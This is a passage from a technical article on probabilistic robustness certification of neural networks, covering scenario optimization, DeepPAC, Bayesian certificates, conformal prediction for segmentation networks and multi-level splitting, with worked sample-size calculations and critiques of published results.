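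In the paper's image experiments, Anderson and Sojoudi picked one wrong class at random for each image and bounded the margin against that class alone, instead of using either of these approaches. A certificate for an image of a 3 might therefore cover confusion with a 7 but not with an 8. Using the minimum over all wrong classes would have covered them all without extra queries.

Splitting the conditions can still make sense when the tester wants to know where the output lies, because each condition then gets its own region, and the intersection of these regions can be smaller than any one of them.

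### A controller that loses its connections

Anderson and Sojoudi illustrate the general method on a system of ten linked nodes. A graph neural network, which combines information from connected nodes, computes the control signals for 20 time steps. The noise makes the controller lose each link with probability 0.2. The output is the states of the first two nodes at the end of the run. It is safe if the first node's state is at least −0.05, so the margin is that state plus 0.05.

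Anderson and Sojoudi enclosed the outputs in a disc, which has three variables (two coordinates for the centre and a radius). At ε = 0.05 and δ = 10^-5, their formula gives 581 samples, while the exact bound would have required 324. They then solved the problem with different weights on the disc's size.

| Weight λ on size | Lowest margin in the disc | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0058 | Yes |
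| 1 | 0.0054 | Yes |
| 100 | −0.0061 | No |

With no weight on size, the best disc is so large that it is almost flat near its closest point to the safety boundary. It therefore behaves like a half-space, and its lowest margin is effectively the smallest margin in the sample. A tester who wanted only that number could have used 225 draws and no solver. With a weight of 1, the disc is much smaller and the bound hardly changes. With a weight of 100, the disc fits closely around the outputs, but its curved edge crosses the safety boundary into an area the controller may never reach, so the method no longer certifies safety. The same pattern appears in their test of a small network with two inputs and two outputs, where the bound falls from 0.423 to 0.419 and then to −1.107.

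Anderson and Sojoudi also tried a stricter requirement, that the first state end between −0.05 and 0. This requirement has two conditions, so they halved ε and δ and drew 1,217 samples for each condition. The method again certified the controller at weights of 0 and 1 but not at 100. The overlap of the two discs was in one sense looser at 100 than at 1, which is possible because a heavier penalty on each disc doesn't guarantee a smaller intersection.

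### A safe network that the tightest disc fails to certify

A smaller example, simple enough to check by hand, shows the difference between a region's quality and its usefulness for safety. The network has two inputs and two outputs and replaces every negative number with zero, an operation called ReLU. The noisy input is uniform on a diamond centred at (1, 0) whose corners lie one unit from the centre. ReLU moves inputs in the lower half of the diamond onto the horizontal axis, so the outputs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Anderson and Sojoudi call an output safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5. That coordinate is never below zero, so the network is safe with probability one and its margin is never less than 0.5.

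The smallest disc that contains this triangle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. It reaches down to −1, past the limit of −0.5, although no output lies in its lower half. A tester who first computes the tightest disc and then checks it for safety would therefore refuse to certify a network that cannot fail. With N samples the disc is slightly smaller, but the result is the same.

Anderson and Sojoudi solve their combined problem with λ = 0.1, and the solution certifies the network. In the limit of many samples, the best disc is centred about 1.18 above the axis and has a radius of about 1.55. It is larger than the tightest disc, but its lowest point is about −0.37, which leaves a margin of 0.13.

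Anderson and Sojoudi present the example as an argument for including safety in the optimization. It also shows that a disc can need more samples and certify a smaller margin when safety is the only question. Half of all noisy inputs give an output exactly on the axis, so the smallest sampled margin is almost certain to be the true value of 0.5. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-5, using the smallest sampled margin takes 110 samples, while the disc needs 291 by the paper's formula and certifies about a quarter of the margin.

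### DeepPAC: a linear model of the margin

Scenario optimization can also model how the margin depends on the input. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) do this with black-box access in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*. Their program, DeepPAC, samples inputs uniformly within a given radius of an image and queries the network's scores. For each wrong class, it fits an affine formula for the margin, a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values, with coefficients that minimize the largest error over all samples. It then finds the formula's lowest value within the radius, by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range lowers the margin, and subtracts the largest error. The network passes if the result is positive for every wrong class.

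Their worked example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the method needs 2,182 samples. The fitted formula for the margin is 22.405 − 2.800x₁ + 9.095x₂, with a largest error of 9.821. Its minimum is 10.510, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Subtracting the largest error leaves 0.689, so the network passes, though the error of the linear fit offsets nearly all of the predicted margin.

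With n_x inputs and n_y classes, the optimization problem has (n_x + 1)(n_y − 1) + 1 variables, or 7,066 for MNIST, which has 784 pixels and ten digits. At ε = 0.001 and δ = 10^-5, the formula then requires about 14 million samples. Even the exact binomial bound requires about 7.4 million, compared with 11,508 for the smallest margin. The size of the optimization problem is also an obstacle, and Li and colleagues report that MNIST exhausted 10 gigabytes of memory even at the very lax tolerance of 0.4.

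In practice, DeepPAC's developers avoid the full problem. They fit each wrong class separately, using a small sample to find the most influential pixels and a larger one to refine only those pixels' coefficients. For MNIST at ε = 0.01, the sample sizes were 2,000 and 8,000. They then freeze the coefficients and measure the largest error again on fresh draws. Since the error is now the only variable, the same one-variable bound applies as for the smallest margin. DeepPAC as its developers ran it therefore does not need the 14 million samples that the original formulation requires.

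Anderson and Sojoudi compared the full version of DeepPAC with the smallest sampled margin on a classifier with two inputs. The bounds were close when the noise was weak, but the gap grew with the noise. At a radius of 0.4, the smallest sampled margin certified the network on average and DeepPAC did not. They explain that a linear formula can't follow a curved margin over a large area. DeepPAC can never give the higher bound on the same samples. Its bound is the formula's lowest value minus the largest error, and no sampled margin can be lower than that, because each is at least the formula's value at that input minus the largest error. The smallest sampled margin also needs fewer samples.

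Li and colleagues instead wanted to estimate the largest radius within which no input fails, and they judged DeepPAC by that standard on 12 MNIST networks. For comparison, they used ERAN to prove a safe radius and an attack algorithm, PGD, to find an unsafe one. DeepPAC's estimates mostly fell between the two. PROVERO's radii were often above 100 on a pixel scale of 255, larger than the radii at which PGD had found failures. Li and colleagues concluded that DeepPAC is more accurate.

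That conclusion applies to worst-case inputs. PROVERO bounds the share of random inputs that fail, which can be tiny at a radius where an attacker succeeds easily, so its larger radii aren't errors. DeepPAC also offers no worst-case guarantee. Up to a fraction ε of inputs may deviate from the formula by more than the measured error, and random sampling almost never tests the extreme input where the formula is lowest. DeepPAC is therefore more cautious than the tolerance requires for random noise, while for attacks it gives an estimate that agreed with other methods on the networks tested.

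### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian tester starts from a probability distribution over the unknown failure probability p and updates it using the samples. In 2004 Zakrzewski applied this approach to neural networks, assuming that before the test every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. According to Anderson and Sojoudi, his certificate requires N ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) − 1 samples with no failures. At ε = 0.001 and δ = 10^-5, this is 11,512 samples.

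The result nearly matches 11,508 because the Bayesian and frequentist formulas differ only by one in the exponent. After N successes, the updated probability that p exceeds ε is (1 − ε)^(N + 1). The frequentist bound, which assumes nothing about p beforehand, is (1 − ε)^N. When both are calculated exactly, the Bayesian tester needs 11,507 samples instead of 11,508.

The Bayesian tester may say that this particular network violates the tolerance with probability at most δ, which is the statement most buyers want. But this probability is only as reliable as the assumed distribution of p. A uniform distribution gives a network only a 0.1% chance of meeting a tolerance of 0.001 before testing, and Zakrzewski considered it very conservative. It is not conservative for a supplier whose networks all narrowly violate the tolerance, because every certificate issued to that supplier would be false.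 The frequentist certificate needs no assumption about p, but it gives no probability for a particular network.

Anderson and Sojoudi ran both methods on four MNIST networks, with ten images per network, and found that theirs succeeded whenever Zakrzewski's did. The percentages of certified images are identical in every setting, as expected, because both methods certify an image only when no sampled margin is negative. Their method also gives the size of the margin, such as 14.11 where the Bayesian certificate establishes only that the margin is at least zero.

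The same results show that a network can have a positive average margin bound even when many images receive no certificate. The paper's main measure is the margin bound averaged over the images, and it marks a network as certified on average when this is positive. For a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, at a noise radius of 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the average bound is 4.83, but only 80% of the images received a certificate, because a few large margins outweighed the negative ones. The percentage of certified images is more informative about safety, although it covers only one randomly chosen wrong digit per image.

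### Searching for the largest safe radius

Testers often want to know how much noise a network can take, rather than whether it passes at one noise level. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020), a preprint that Anderson submitted and then withdrew in January 2023, reports as its main result that its method certified MNIST classifiers against uniform noise up to a radius nearly 50 times larger than the best existing method could. Testers can search for the largest radius that passes by bisection. They pick a range of radii, test the middle one, move to the upper half if the network passes or the lower half if it fails, and repeat.

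Each step of a bisection could draw an unlucky sample, so the tester has to divide δ among the steps, as with a supplier's repeated attempts. With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and a total δ of 10^-5, each step needs 13,809 samples instead of 11,508. Li and colleagues find their reported DeepPAC and PROVERO radii by binary search, so the same correction applies to any confidence statement about those radii.

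Bisection also treats a pass at one radius as evidence that all smaller radii are safe, and dividing δ does not fix this. The assumption holds for a worst-case guarantee, because the larger set of inputs contains the smaller one, but it may not hold for a failure probability. Suppose a network has a single input whose clean value is 0, and it fails only when noise moves that input by between 0.10 and 0.12 in either direction. Under uniform noise of radius 0.12, it fails one time in six. At radius 3, most draws land far beyond that band, and the failure probability drops to 0.67%. A tester with a tolerance of 1% would certify radius 3 and could wrongly infer that radius 0.12 is also safe.

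The inference is weaker for images because they have so many dimensions. A uniform draw for the road-sign photograph stays within half the radius only if all 150,528 numbers do, which has a probability of 2^-150,528. Tests at one radius therefore contain practically no information about noise half that size. Failure rates usually rise with the noise level, as in the PRBench averages, but this is an empirical pattern that the certificate doesn't depend on or establish.

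A tester who needs a claim about several noise levels can list the radii in advance, test them from smallest to largest, and stop at the first failed test. Every radius that passed is then certified with a joint confidence of 1 − δ, without dividing δ among the tests. A certificate can be false only if the network passed at the smallest listed radius where it violates the tolerance, and the chance of that is at most δ. This holds even if the failure probability rises and falls with the radius. However, the guarantee covers only the listed radii, and a fine grid requires many more tests than bisection.

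## Bounding the whole output: conformal prediction for image segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, sky or pedestrian. BiSeNet, a segmentation network for street scenes, takes images of 720 by 960 pixels and computes a score for each of 12 classes at each pixel, or 8,294,400 scores per image. A certificate that lists the pixels that keep their labels under noise is more useful than a test that counts any change as a failure. Some pixel on the edge between two objects will almost always change its label, so such a test would reject every network.

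The methods described so far need too many samples to bound the whole output of a segmentation network. To certify each pixel separately and still guarantee all the labels jointly, the tester must divide ε among 691,200 pixels. At ε = 0.001 and δ = 10^-5, the zero-failure test then takes about 17 billion samples. Fitting a ball around the outputs by scenario optimization takes more than 8 billion, because the ball's centre alone has 8,294,400 coordinates to adjust.

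*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction with about 12,000 samples per image. Conformal prediction sets a threshold at a chosen rank among the scores of fresh samples, so that a new sample's score falls below it with known probability. The method uses separate samples beforehand to fix the shape of the region that bounds the output, so only the region's size remains to be chosen.

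### A box whose size comes from a rank

The basic method comes from an earlier paper by largely the same group, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*. It needs black-box access to the class scores and produces a box, meaning an interval for every score:

1. Draw t noisy images, the training samples, and run the network on them. For each score k, record the average c(k) and the largest distance from that average, τ_k. A small minimum value keeps τ_k above zero.
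2. Draw m fresh noisy images, the calibration samples. For each output y, compute the deviation R = max over k of |y(k) − c(k)| / τ_k. The literature calls R a nonconformity score.
3. Sort the m deviations and take the ℓ-th smallest, R_ℓ.
4. Report the box in which every score k lies between c(k) − τ_k·R_ℓ and c(k) + τ_k·R_ℓ.

A new output lies in the box exactly when its deviation is at most R_ℓ, so whether millions of scores all stay within their intervals depends on one number.

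Suppose a pixel has only two classes, road and sky, with average scores of 4 and 1 and scales of 0.5 and 0.2. A noisy image that gives 4.4 and 0.9 has a deviation of 0.8 at this pixel, because 0.4/0.5 is larger than 0.1/0.2. If the calibration samples give R_ℓ = 1.3, the box contains road scores from 3.35 to 4.65 and sky scores from 0.74 to 1.26. The intervals don't overlap, so every output in the box labels the pixel as road.

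Hashemi and colleagues call such a pixel robust if the network also labels it as road in the clean image, and non-robust if the clean label is different. If the intervals overlap, they call the pixel unknown. Whenever the output lies in the box, all robust pixels keep their labels at once, so the tester doesn't have to divide ε among them.

### Average coverage and coverage with confidence

The coverage of a box is the probability that a new noisy output falls inside it. Conformal prediction offers two different guarantees about coverage.

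The usual guarantee is a probability averaged over all the calibration samples the tester might have drawn. If the m calibration deviations and the deviation of one new image are all different, the new one is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks, so it is at most R_ℓ with probability ℓ/(m + 1). Setting ℓ to (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, makes this probability at least 1 − ε. If the tester repeated the whole calibration many times, some boxes would cover too little and others more than necessary.

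A tester normally calibrates once and wants to know the coverage of the resulting box. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, calculate that with 100 calibration samples and ε = 0.05, the usual rank has a 43.6% chance of giving a box with less than 95% coverage.

The guarantee with confidence 1 − δ follows from the distribution of the coverage, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) derives. Let F(r) be the probability that a new noisy image has a deviation of at most r, so that the box's coverage is F(R_ℓ). If the deviations vary continuously, applying F to each of the m deviations gives independent numbers that are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the network. The coverage is the ℓ-th smallest of these numbers, so it has a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution. Its mean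 is ℓ/(m + 1), which is the average guarantee.

The coverage falls below 1 − ε exactly when at least ℓ of the uniform numbers do, or equivalently when at most m − ℓ of them are 1 − ε or more. Each number is that large with probability ε, so

The probability that coverage falls below 1 − ε is Σ C(m, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(m − i), where the sum runs from i = 0 to m − ℓ.

This is the Clopper–Pearson formula, with the m − ℓ samples outside the box counted as failures. Ties between deviations can only raise the coverage.

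For BiSeNet, Hashemi and colleagues used m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999, so one calibration sample may lie outside the box. At ε = 0.001 the sum has two terms:

0.999^8000 + 8000 · 0.001 · 0.999^7999 = 0.00033 + 0.00268 = 0.0030.

With 99.7% confidence, the box therefore contains at least 99.9% of future noisy outputs. The next table shows how the choice of rank affects both percentages.

| Rank ℓ of 8,000 | Average share of outputs outside the box | Chance that coverage is below 99.9% |
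|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.000125 | 0.0003 |
| 7,999 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |
| 7,998 | 0.000375 | 0.014 |
| 7,993 | 0.0010 | 0.45 |

The last row is the usual rank for an average coverage of 99.9%. Lowering the error allowance to 10^-5 takes 11,508 samples at the highest rank, as in the zero-failure test, or 14,231 with one sample left outside. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends 1,000 calibration samples for most purposes. That is too few here, because even the highest rank would leave a 37% chance that the coverage is below 99.9%.

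The average guarantee requires only that the order of the samples carry no information. The guarantee with confidence also requires independent samples, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. If the samples are dependent or the noise changes after calibration, the coverage may not follow the Beta distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) starts from this problem. A tester who generates the noise by computer can ensure that the samples are independent.

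### Why eight million scores need a different shape

The box widens as the number of scores grows, because the worst score determines R. With 4,000 training samples, a given score in a new image has about a 1 in 4,001 chance of being further from its average than it was in any training sample. Each image has 8,294,400 scores, so about 2,000 of them exceed their training range on average. Nearly every image therefore has a deviation above 1, and one erratic score can widen the intervals of all the others.

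In their earlier work, the group trained a small network to approximate the segmentation network. They computed every output the small network could produce and enlarged that set by a calibrated box of prediction errors. The errors are usually much smaller than the outputs, so this box is usually smaller than one that bounds the outputs directly. But the approximation was sometimes poor, and with many noisy pixels the program that computed the small network's outputs ran out of memory.

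The 2025 paper replaces the small network with what Hashemi and colleagues call a clipping block. They take the outputs from the training samples and form their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For each calibration output, a linear program finds the nearest point in the hull, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single score. They then apply steps 2 to 4 to the differences between the calibration outputs and their nearest points. The final region contains every point within the calibrated error of the hull in each score.

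Solving the linear program with millions of coordinates would still take too long. Hashemi and colleagues therefore first apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training outputs vary most, and form the hull from those directions alone. Whatever this leaves out becomes part of the error they calibrate. A poor choice of directions makes the region larger but doesn't invalidate it, because the calibration samples are independent of the samples that fixed the shape.

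They compared the clipping block with the basic box on a network with 784 inputs and two outputs, using 200,000 calibration samples for each. Of a million fresh outputs, 13 fell outside the box and 12 outside the clipped region, but the clipped region followed the outputs more closely. The rank fixes the expected coverage, so a shape that fits the outputs more closely gives a smaller region at the same coverage.

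### Networks, noise and run times

Hashemi and colleagues tested four segmentation networks on 200 images each. The images came from the datasets Lung Segmentation (chest X-rays), OCTA-500 (retinal scans), and CamVid and Cityscapes (street scenes).

| Data set | Network | Weights (millions) | Scores per image | Calibration samples | Coverage | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
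| Lung Segmentation | UNet1 | 14.8 | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 | UNet2 | 5.5 | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid | BiSeNet | 12.5 | 8,294,400 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes | HRNetV2 | 65.9 | 2,490,368 | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

In each case one calibration sample could lie outside the region. The stated confidence is always 99.7%, although the Beta distribution gives 99.9% for Cityscapes. The Cityscapes test used the basic box, which did about as well there as the more elaborate method. The others used the clipping block with 4,000 training samples. The run time depends mainly on the network's time per image and the number of samples, and hardly on the strength of the noise. Two programs that use the weights, α,β-CROWN and NNV, ran out of memory on the first three networks on the same computer.

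In some tests the noise changed the whole image within a given distance. In others it darkened randomly selected bright pixels, up to 41,472 (6%) of the pixels in a CamVid image. Hashemi and colleagues call these changes adversarial but draw them at random. The label of a "robust" pixel can therefore still change under a deliberately chosen darkening, or under the one random draw in a thousand that the tolerance allows.

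Each certificate covers one image. With separate calibrations, the chance that at least one of 200 certificates is false can reach 45%. Keeping that chance at 0.3% would take 11,102 calibration samples per image, all of which would have to fall inside the region.

On Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues also compare their box with two methods based on randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input and takes the most frequent label. The smoothing methods left between 5% and 39% of pixels uncertified, depending on the settings, while the box left less than 0.08%. They acknowledge that the guarantees differ: the smoothing methods protect the smoothed network's labels against every change within a given radius, while the box covers random changes within that radius. In an image with 6.3 million numbers, a random change at the largest radius tested, 0.82, alters a typical number by about 0.0003.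 If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than a tenth of one grey level, so it's unsurprising that almost no labels changed. An attacker could instead concentrate the same total change on a few pixels.

### When a valid region is too loose

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for a region of any shape, including one too large to be useful. Huang and colleagues note that the set of all possible states counts as a valid region. In segmentation, a loose region leaves pixels marked "unknown" even though their labels never change.

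Hashemi and colleagues measured how loose the certified intervals are for one CamVid image with 41,472 darkened pixels. They ran the network on a million random darkenings and recorded the range of each score. The observed ranges were on average 53% as wide as the certified intervals. About three outputs in a million fell outside the intervals, while the tolerance allows a thousand and the chosen rank would leave out about 250 on average. The intervals are loose because the region contains many points whose calibrated error would be above the threshold, and replacing the region with one interval per score enlarges it further.

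A box is especially loose when scores move together. Suppose noise brightens or darkens a pixel so that its score for sky varies between 2 and 6, while its score for tree is always 1 lower. The network always labels the pixel "sky". But the interval for sky runs from 2 to 6 and the interval for tree runs from 1 to 5, so they overlap and the pixel is unknown.

The clipping block, as Hashemi and colleagues use it, doesn't solve this problem. The hull of the training outputs preserves the constant difference between the two scores, but their labelling procedure uses only a separate interval for each score, which discards that difference. A tester could bound the difference directly. Over the whole region, the sky score exceeds the tree score by at least the smallest difference among the hull's training points, minus the calibrated errors of the two scores. If those errors are small, this bound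 certifies the pixel.

Another remedy is to rotate the box so that its axes align with the directions in which prediction errors vary most. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) does this and reports tighter regions for a simulated quadcopter and a car's powertrain. But the smallest region isn't always the most useful for safety. In the ReLU example, the tightest disc around the outputs failed to certify a safe network.

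A tester who only needs a list of stable pixels does not need a region. The tester uses the training samples to choose the list, for example by taking all pixels whose margin stayed well above zero. The tester then draws fresh noisy images and counts a failure whenever any listed pixel changes its label. If 11,508 images produce no failure, this certifies the whole list at ε = 0.001 and δ = 10^-5. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for a few failures. Correlations between scores do not matter here because the test checks the labels directly.

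### Reachable sets and three ways to certify them

Control engineers use the same methods to estimate a system's reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time. When no reliable model exists, they estimate this set from simulated or recorded runs. Devonport and Arcak did this in 2020 with scenario optimization. Later work used Christoffel functions, which are built from polynomials and can follow irregular shapes. Tebjou and colleagues added conformal prediction in 2023 to reduce the number of samples needed.

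Huang and colleagues bound a whole trajectory at once. They predict each run with a fitted linear model, divide the error at every time step by its typical size, and keep only the largest scaled error. Each run counts as one sample regardless of its length, so the required number of runs doesn't grow with the number of time steps. At ε = δ = 0.05, 59 runs are enough.

Dietrich and colleagues compare three ways to certify an estimated reachable set. They differ in what the tester decides before seeing the data:

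| Method | Decided in advance | Determined by the data |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout test | The region | The number of samples outside it, and from that the tolerance |
| Conformal prediction | The shape and the rank | The size |
| Scenario optimization with discarded samples | The family of shapes and the number of samples to discard | Every adjustable variable |

Conformal prediction and scenario optimization give the same bound when only the size is adjustable. Suppose the tester draws N samples, discards the k with the largest deviations, and looks for the smallest region that contains the rest. The solution is the (N − k)-th smallest deviation, which is also the conformal threshold for rank ℓ = N − k. For a convex problem with d variables, the scenario literature bounds the probability of a false certificate by

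C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i), with the sum running from i = 0 to k + d − 1.

With d = 1, the factor in front equals 1 and the sum ends at k. Since k = N − ℓ, this is the sum derived from the Beta distribution. A disc has three variables, so discarding six samples multiplies the sum by 28 and extends it to i = 8. Both increases arise because the solver can choose among many combinations of samples to discard, whereas with one variable the ranking determines which samples to discard.

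*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) treats ranking as a one-variable scenario problem with discarded samples and recovers the standard conformal guarantee from it. A sequel, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), interprets discarded samples as permitted exceptions in more general design problems and describes this contribution as mainly interpretive.

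Dietrich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that conformal prediction needs more samples. In their test with 1,047 samples and ε = 0.05, it shrank an ellipse around an oscillator's states by 3.2 units of volume, while scenario optimization shrank it by only 0.2. But the two runs used different ranks. The conformal run used the usual rank for average coverage, so its ellipse leaves out 51 samples and has about a 46% chance of covering less than 95% of the states. The scenario run discarded six samples, to keep that chance within 10^-9. At that limit, the exact binomial bound lets either method discard 15 samples, and both would return the same ellipse.

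They also give a closed formula for a tolerance at which the two methods agree, but the formula can't serve as a guarantee. For 1,000 samples and δ = 10^-5, it gives about 0.00004, whereas 1,000 samples without a failure can't guarantee a tolerance below about 0.0114.

### Choosing the rank after seeing the data

The Beta distribution applies only to a rank chosen before seeing the deviations. If a tester looks at the deviations first, picks a rank that gives a small box, and reports the lowest tolerance that rank supports at the chosen δ, the certificate is wrong with probability greater than δ.

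Suppose the tester has 8,000 samples, an error allowance δ of 0.3%, and a choice between the two highest ranks. Rank 8,000 supports a tolerance of 0.00073, and rank 7,999 supports 0.001. Each of these two bounds is false with probability 0.3%, but some sets of 8,000 samples make only one of them false. The probability that at least one is false is about 0.5%, so a tester free to choose between them can exceed the allowance. The union bound covers both choices by allowing each rank an error probability of δ/2, or 0.15%.

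When the region can be chosen completely freely, Dietrich and colleagues divide δ by one more than the number of samples, because the number of samples outside the region could be anything from zero to all of them. With δ = 10^-9, this raises the average bound from the holdout test's 0.0226 to 0.0280 at 1,500 samples, and from 0.0073 to 0.0084 at 15,000.

The holdout test avoids the correction because its region doesn't move.

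A conformal tester can avoid it too, by fixing the tolerance and the lowest acceptable rank in advance. A box from a higher rank contains every box from a lower one, so if the smallest acceptable box has enough coverage, all the larger ones do too. With 8,000 samples and ε = 0.001, a tester who sets the minimum rank at 7,999 beforehand can choose either of the top two ranks after seeing the data and still claim 99.7% confidence.

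## Failures too rare to sample: multi-level splitting

Every certificate described so far samples from the noise distribution itself, so a very small tolerance takes an enormous number of queries. At ε = 10^-9, the zero-failure test needs about 3 billion samples for δ = 0.05 and 11.5 billion for δ = 10^-5. On a network that takes 70.9 milliseconds per image, as in the PROVERO example, the larger test would take about 26 years. Large fleets need tolerances this small. If a million cars each process 30 frames a second for an hour a day, a failure probability of 10^-9 per frame still means about 108 misread frames a day.

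Multi-level splitting estimates the probabilities of rare failures with far fewer queries, but it needs the network's scores, not just its labels. Kahn and Harris published the idea in 1951 in work on particle transmission, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

### A chain of falling thresholds

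The method splits one rare event into several common ones. Choose margin thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K, with L_K = 0. An input that fails has a margin below all of them, so

p = P(margin ≤ L₁) · P(margin ≤ L₂ | margin ≤ L₁) · … · P(margin ≤ 0 | margin ≤ L_(K−1)).

The vertical bar means "given that". Webb and colleagues count a margin of exactly zero as a failure. If each factor is about 0.1, the tester can estimate each one from a modest sample, even though their product is tiny. The algorithm picks the thresholds as it runs:

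1. Draw N noisy inputs and compute their margins.
2. Set the threshold at the margin that separates the lowest tenth from the rest, or at zero if that margin is negative.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of inputs at or below the threshold. If the threshold is zero, stop and report the result.
4. If the running estimate has fallen below a preset minimum, stop and report zero.
5. Discard the inputs above the threshold and draw N copies at random from the survivors.
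6. Move each copy by M small random steps that keep it below the threshold, and return to step 2.

Step 4 is an addition by Webb and colleagues. Without it, the algorithm would never finish on a network that cannot fail.

Step 6 uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution by taking a random walk through it. Each move in the walk proposes a slightly changed image, which the algorithm rejects if its margin is above the threshold. Otherwise, the algorithm accepts the image with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the noise distribution compared with the old one. After enough moves, the copies should be spread out like independent draws of noise with a margin at or below the threshold.

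Suppose the lowest tenth of 1,000 noisy road-sign images have margins of at most 0.35. The algorithm copies those 100 images until it has 1,000 again, then randomly changes the noise in each copy while keeping its margin at or below 0.35. The lowest tenth of the new set might have margins below 0.22, which corresponds to the worst 1% of all noise. The next round reaches the worst 0.1%, and so on until the threshold reaches zero.

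This requires more knowledge of the noise than the earlier tests did. Someone who can only draw images from a camera simulator cannot compute how likely one image is compared with another.

### What splitting saves

If p = 10^-12 and each threshold keeps a tenth of the inputs, the chain has twelve levels. With 1,000 independent draws at each level, each estimated share has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 · 1,000) = 0.009. The relative variances of independent factors approximately add, so the product of the twelve shares has a relative variance of about 0.108. The typical error is the square root of that, about 33%.

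Direct sampling would take about 9.3 trillion draws to reach the same precision. Splitting takes about 11 million queries, because it moves each of 1,000 copies 1,000 times between successive levels. A failure probability a million times smaller adds only six levels, since the number of levels grows with ln(1/p). The 33% is an ideal figure because it assumes that the moved copies are independent draws.

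### Tests against direct sampling and formal proofs

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already proved that the network can violate 172 of 500 safety properties and cannot violate the other 328. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, splitting found a violation for all 172 and reported a violation probability of zero for all 328. Direct sampling missed the eight rarest violations despite using 10 billion draws, and it took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. Where direct sampling gave reliable estimates, the two methods agreed.

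Keeping a quarter or a half of the inputs at each level, instead of a tenth, biased the estimates for rare failures, while changing the number of inputs, N, between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference.

On larger networks, the estimates could be checked only against direct sampling, and only at noise levels where failures were common enough to sample. For MNIST, 250 moves per copy gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images contain about four times as many numbers and needed more moves. The largest network had about two million weights and classified CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Memory limited the algorithm to 300 inputs at a time, so each level kept only about 30 survivors. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for five million direct draws, and the results again agreed.

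Webb and colleagues also followed an MNIST network through training designed to make it provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. At a noise radius of 0.2, the failure probability estimated by splitting fell during training, but at 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. A proof at 0.1 could not reveal this side effect. In this experiment, the algorithm reported zero only when its estimate fell below e^-250, or about 3 × 10^-109, which is far too small to check by direct sampling.

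### Why the result is not a certificate

When splitting finds a failing input, the tester can confirm the failure by submitting that input again, but there is no such check for a report of zero. That report shows only that the algorithm's estimate of the failure probability is below the preset minimum, although Webb and colleagues treat it as showing that the probability itself is that low.

The estimate can be badly wrong when a falling margin does not lead toward the failures. Suppose that one noise pattern, with a probability of 10^-6, makes the road-sign classifier read 80 km/h. Images that nearly match the pattern have a margin of 0.6. Elsewhere the margin declines gradually as the noise gets worse, but never falls below 0.2. With 10,000 initial draws, there is a 99% chance that none hits the pattern. The algorithm then discards the images near the pattern, because their margins are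 high, and follows the decline toward 0.2. If its moves are too small to jump to the pattern, the thresholds never reach zero and it reports a failure probability of zero. Plain random sampling with 11.5 million noisy images would find at least one failure with probability 99.999%.

In the remaining 1% of runs, one initial draw hits the pattern, survives every threshold, and leads to an estimate of about 10^-4. The average over all runs is therefore 10^-6, the correct value, although practically no single run gives it. Webb and colleagues cite a proof that splitting is unbiased under ideal conditions, but an unbiased estimator can still be too low almost every time. Repeating the run doesn't help much either. They ran the algorithm 30 times per estimate and found almost no spread, but in this example there is a 74% probability that all 30 runs would give zero and so show no spread at all.

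The failure in this case comes from the random walk, which doesn't reach every part of the region it is supposed to sample. Statisticians call this poor mixing, and outputs alone can't rule it out. The chain of probabilities itself is sound. Truly independent draws below each threshold would soon find the pattern. Once the thresholds had excluded all but the worst 10^-5 of the noise, one draw in ten would hit it.

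### A test with an error allowance

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) changes the algorithm so that, under ideal sampling, its error follows a known distribution. At each step, the new version replaces one of its N inputs, the one with the highest margin. It makes that margin the new threshold and draws the replacement from inputs with margins below it.

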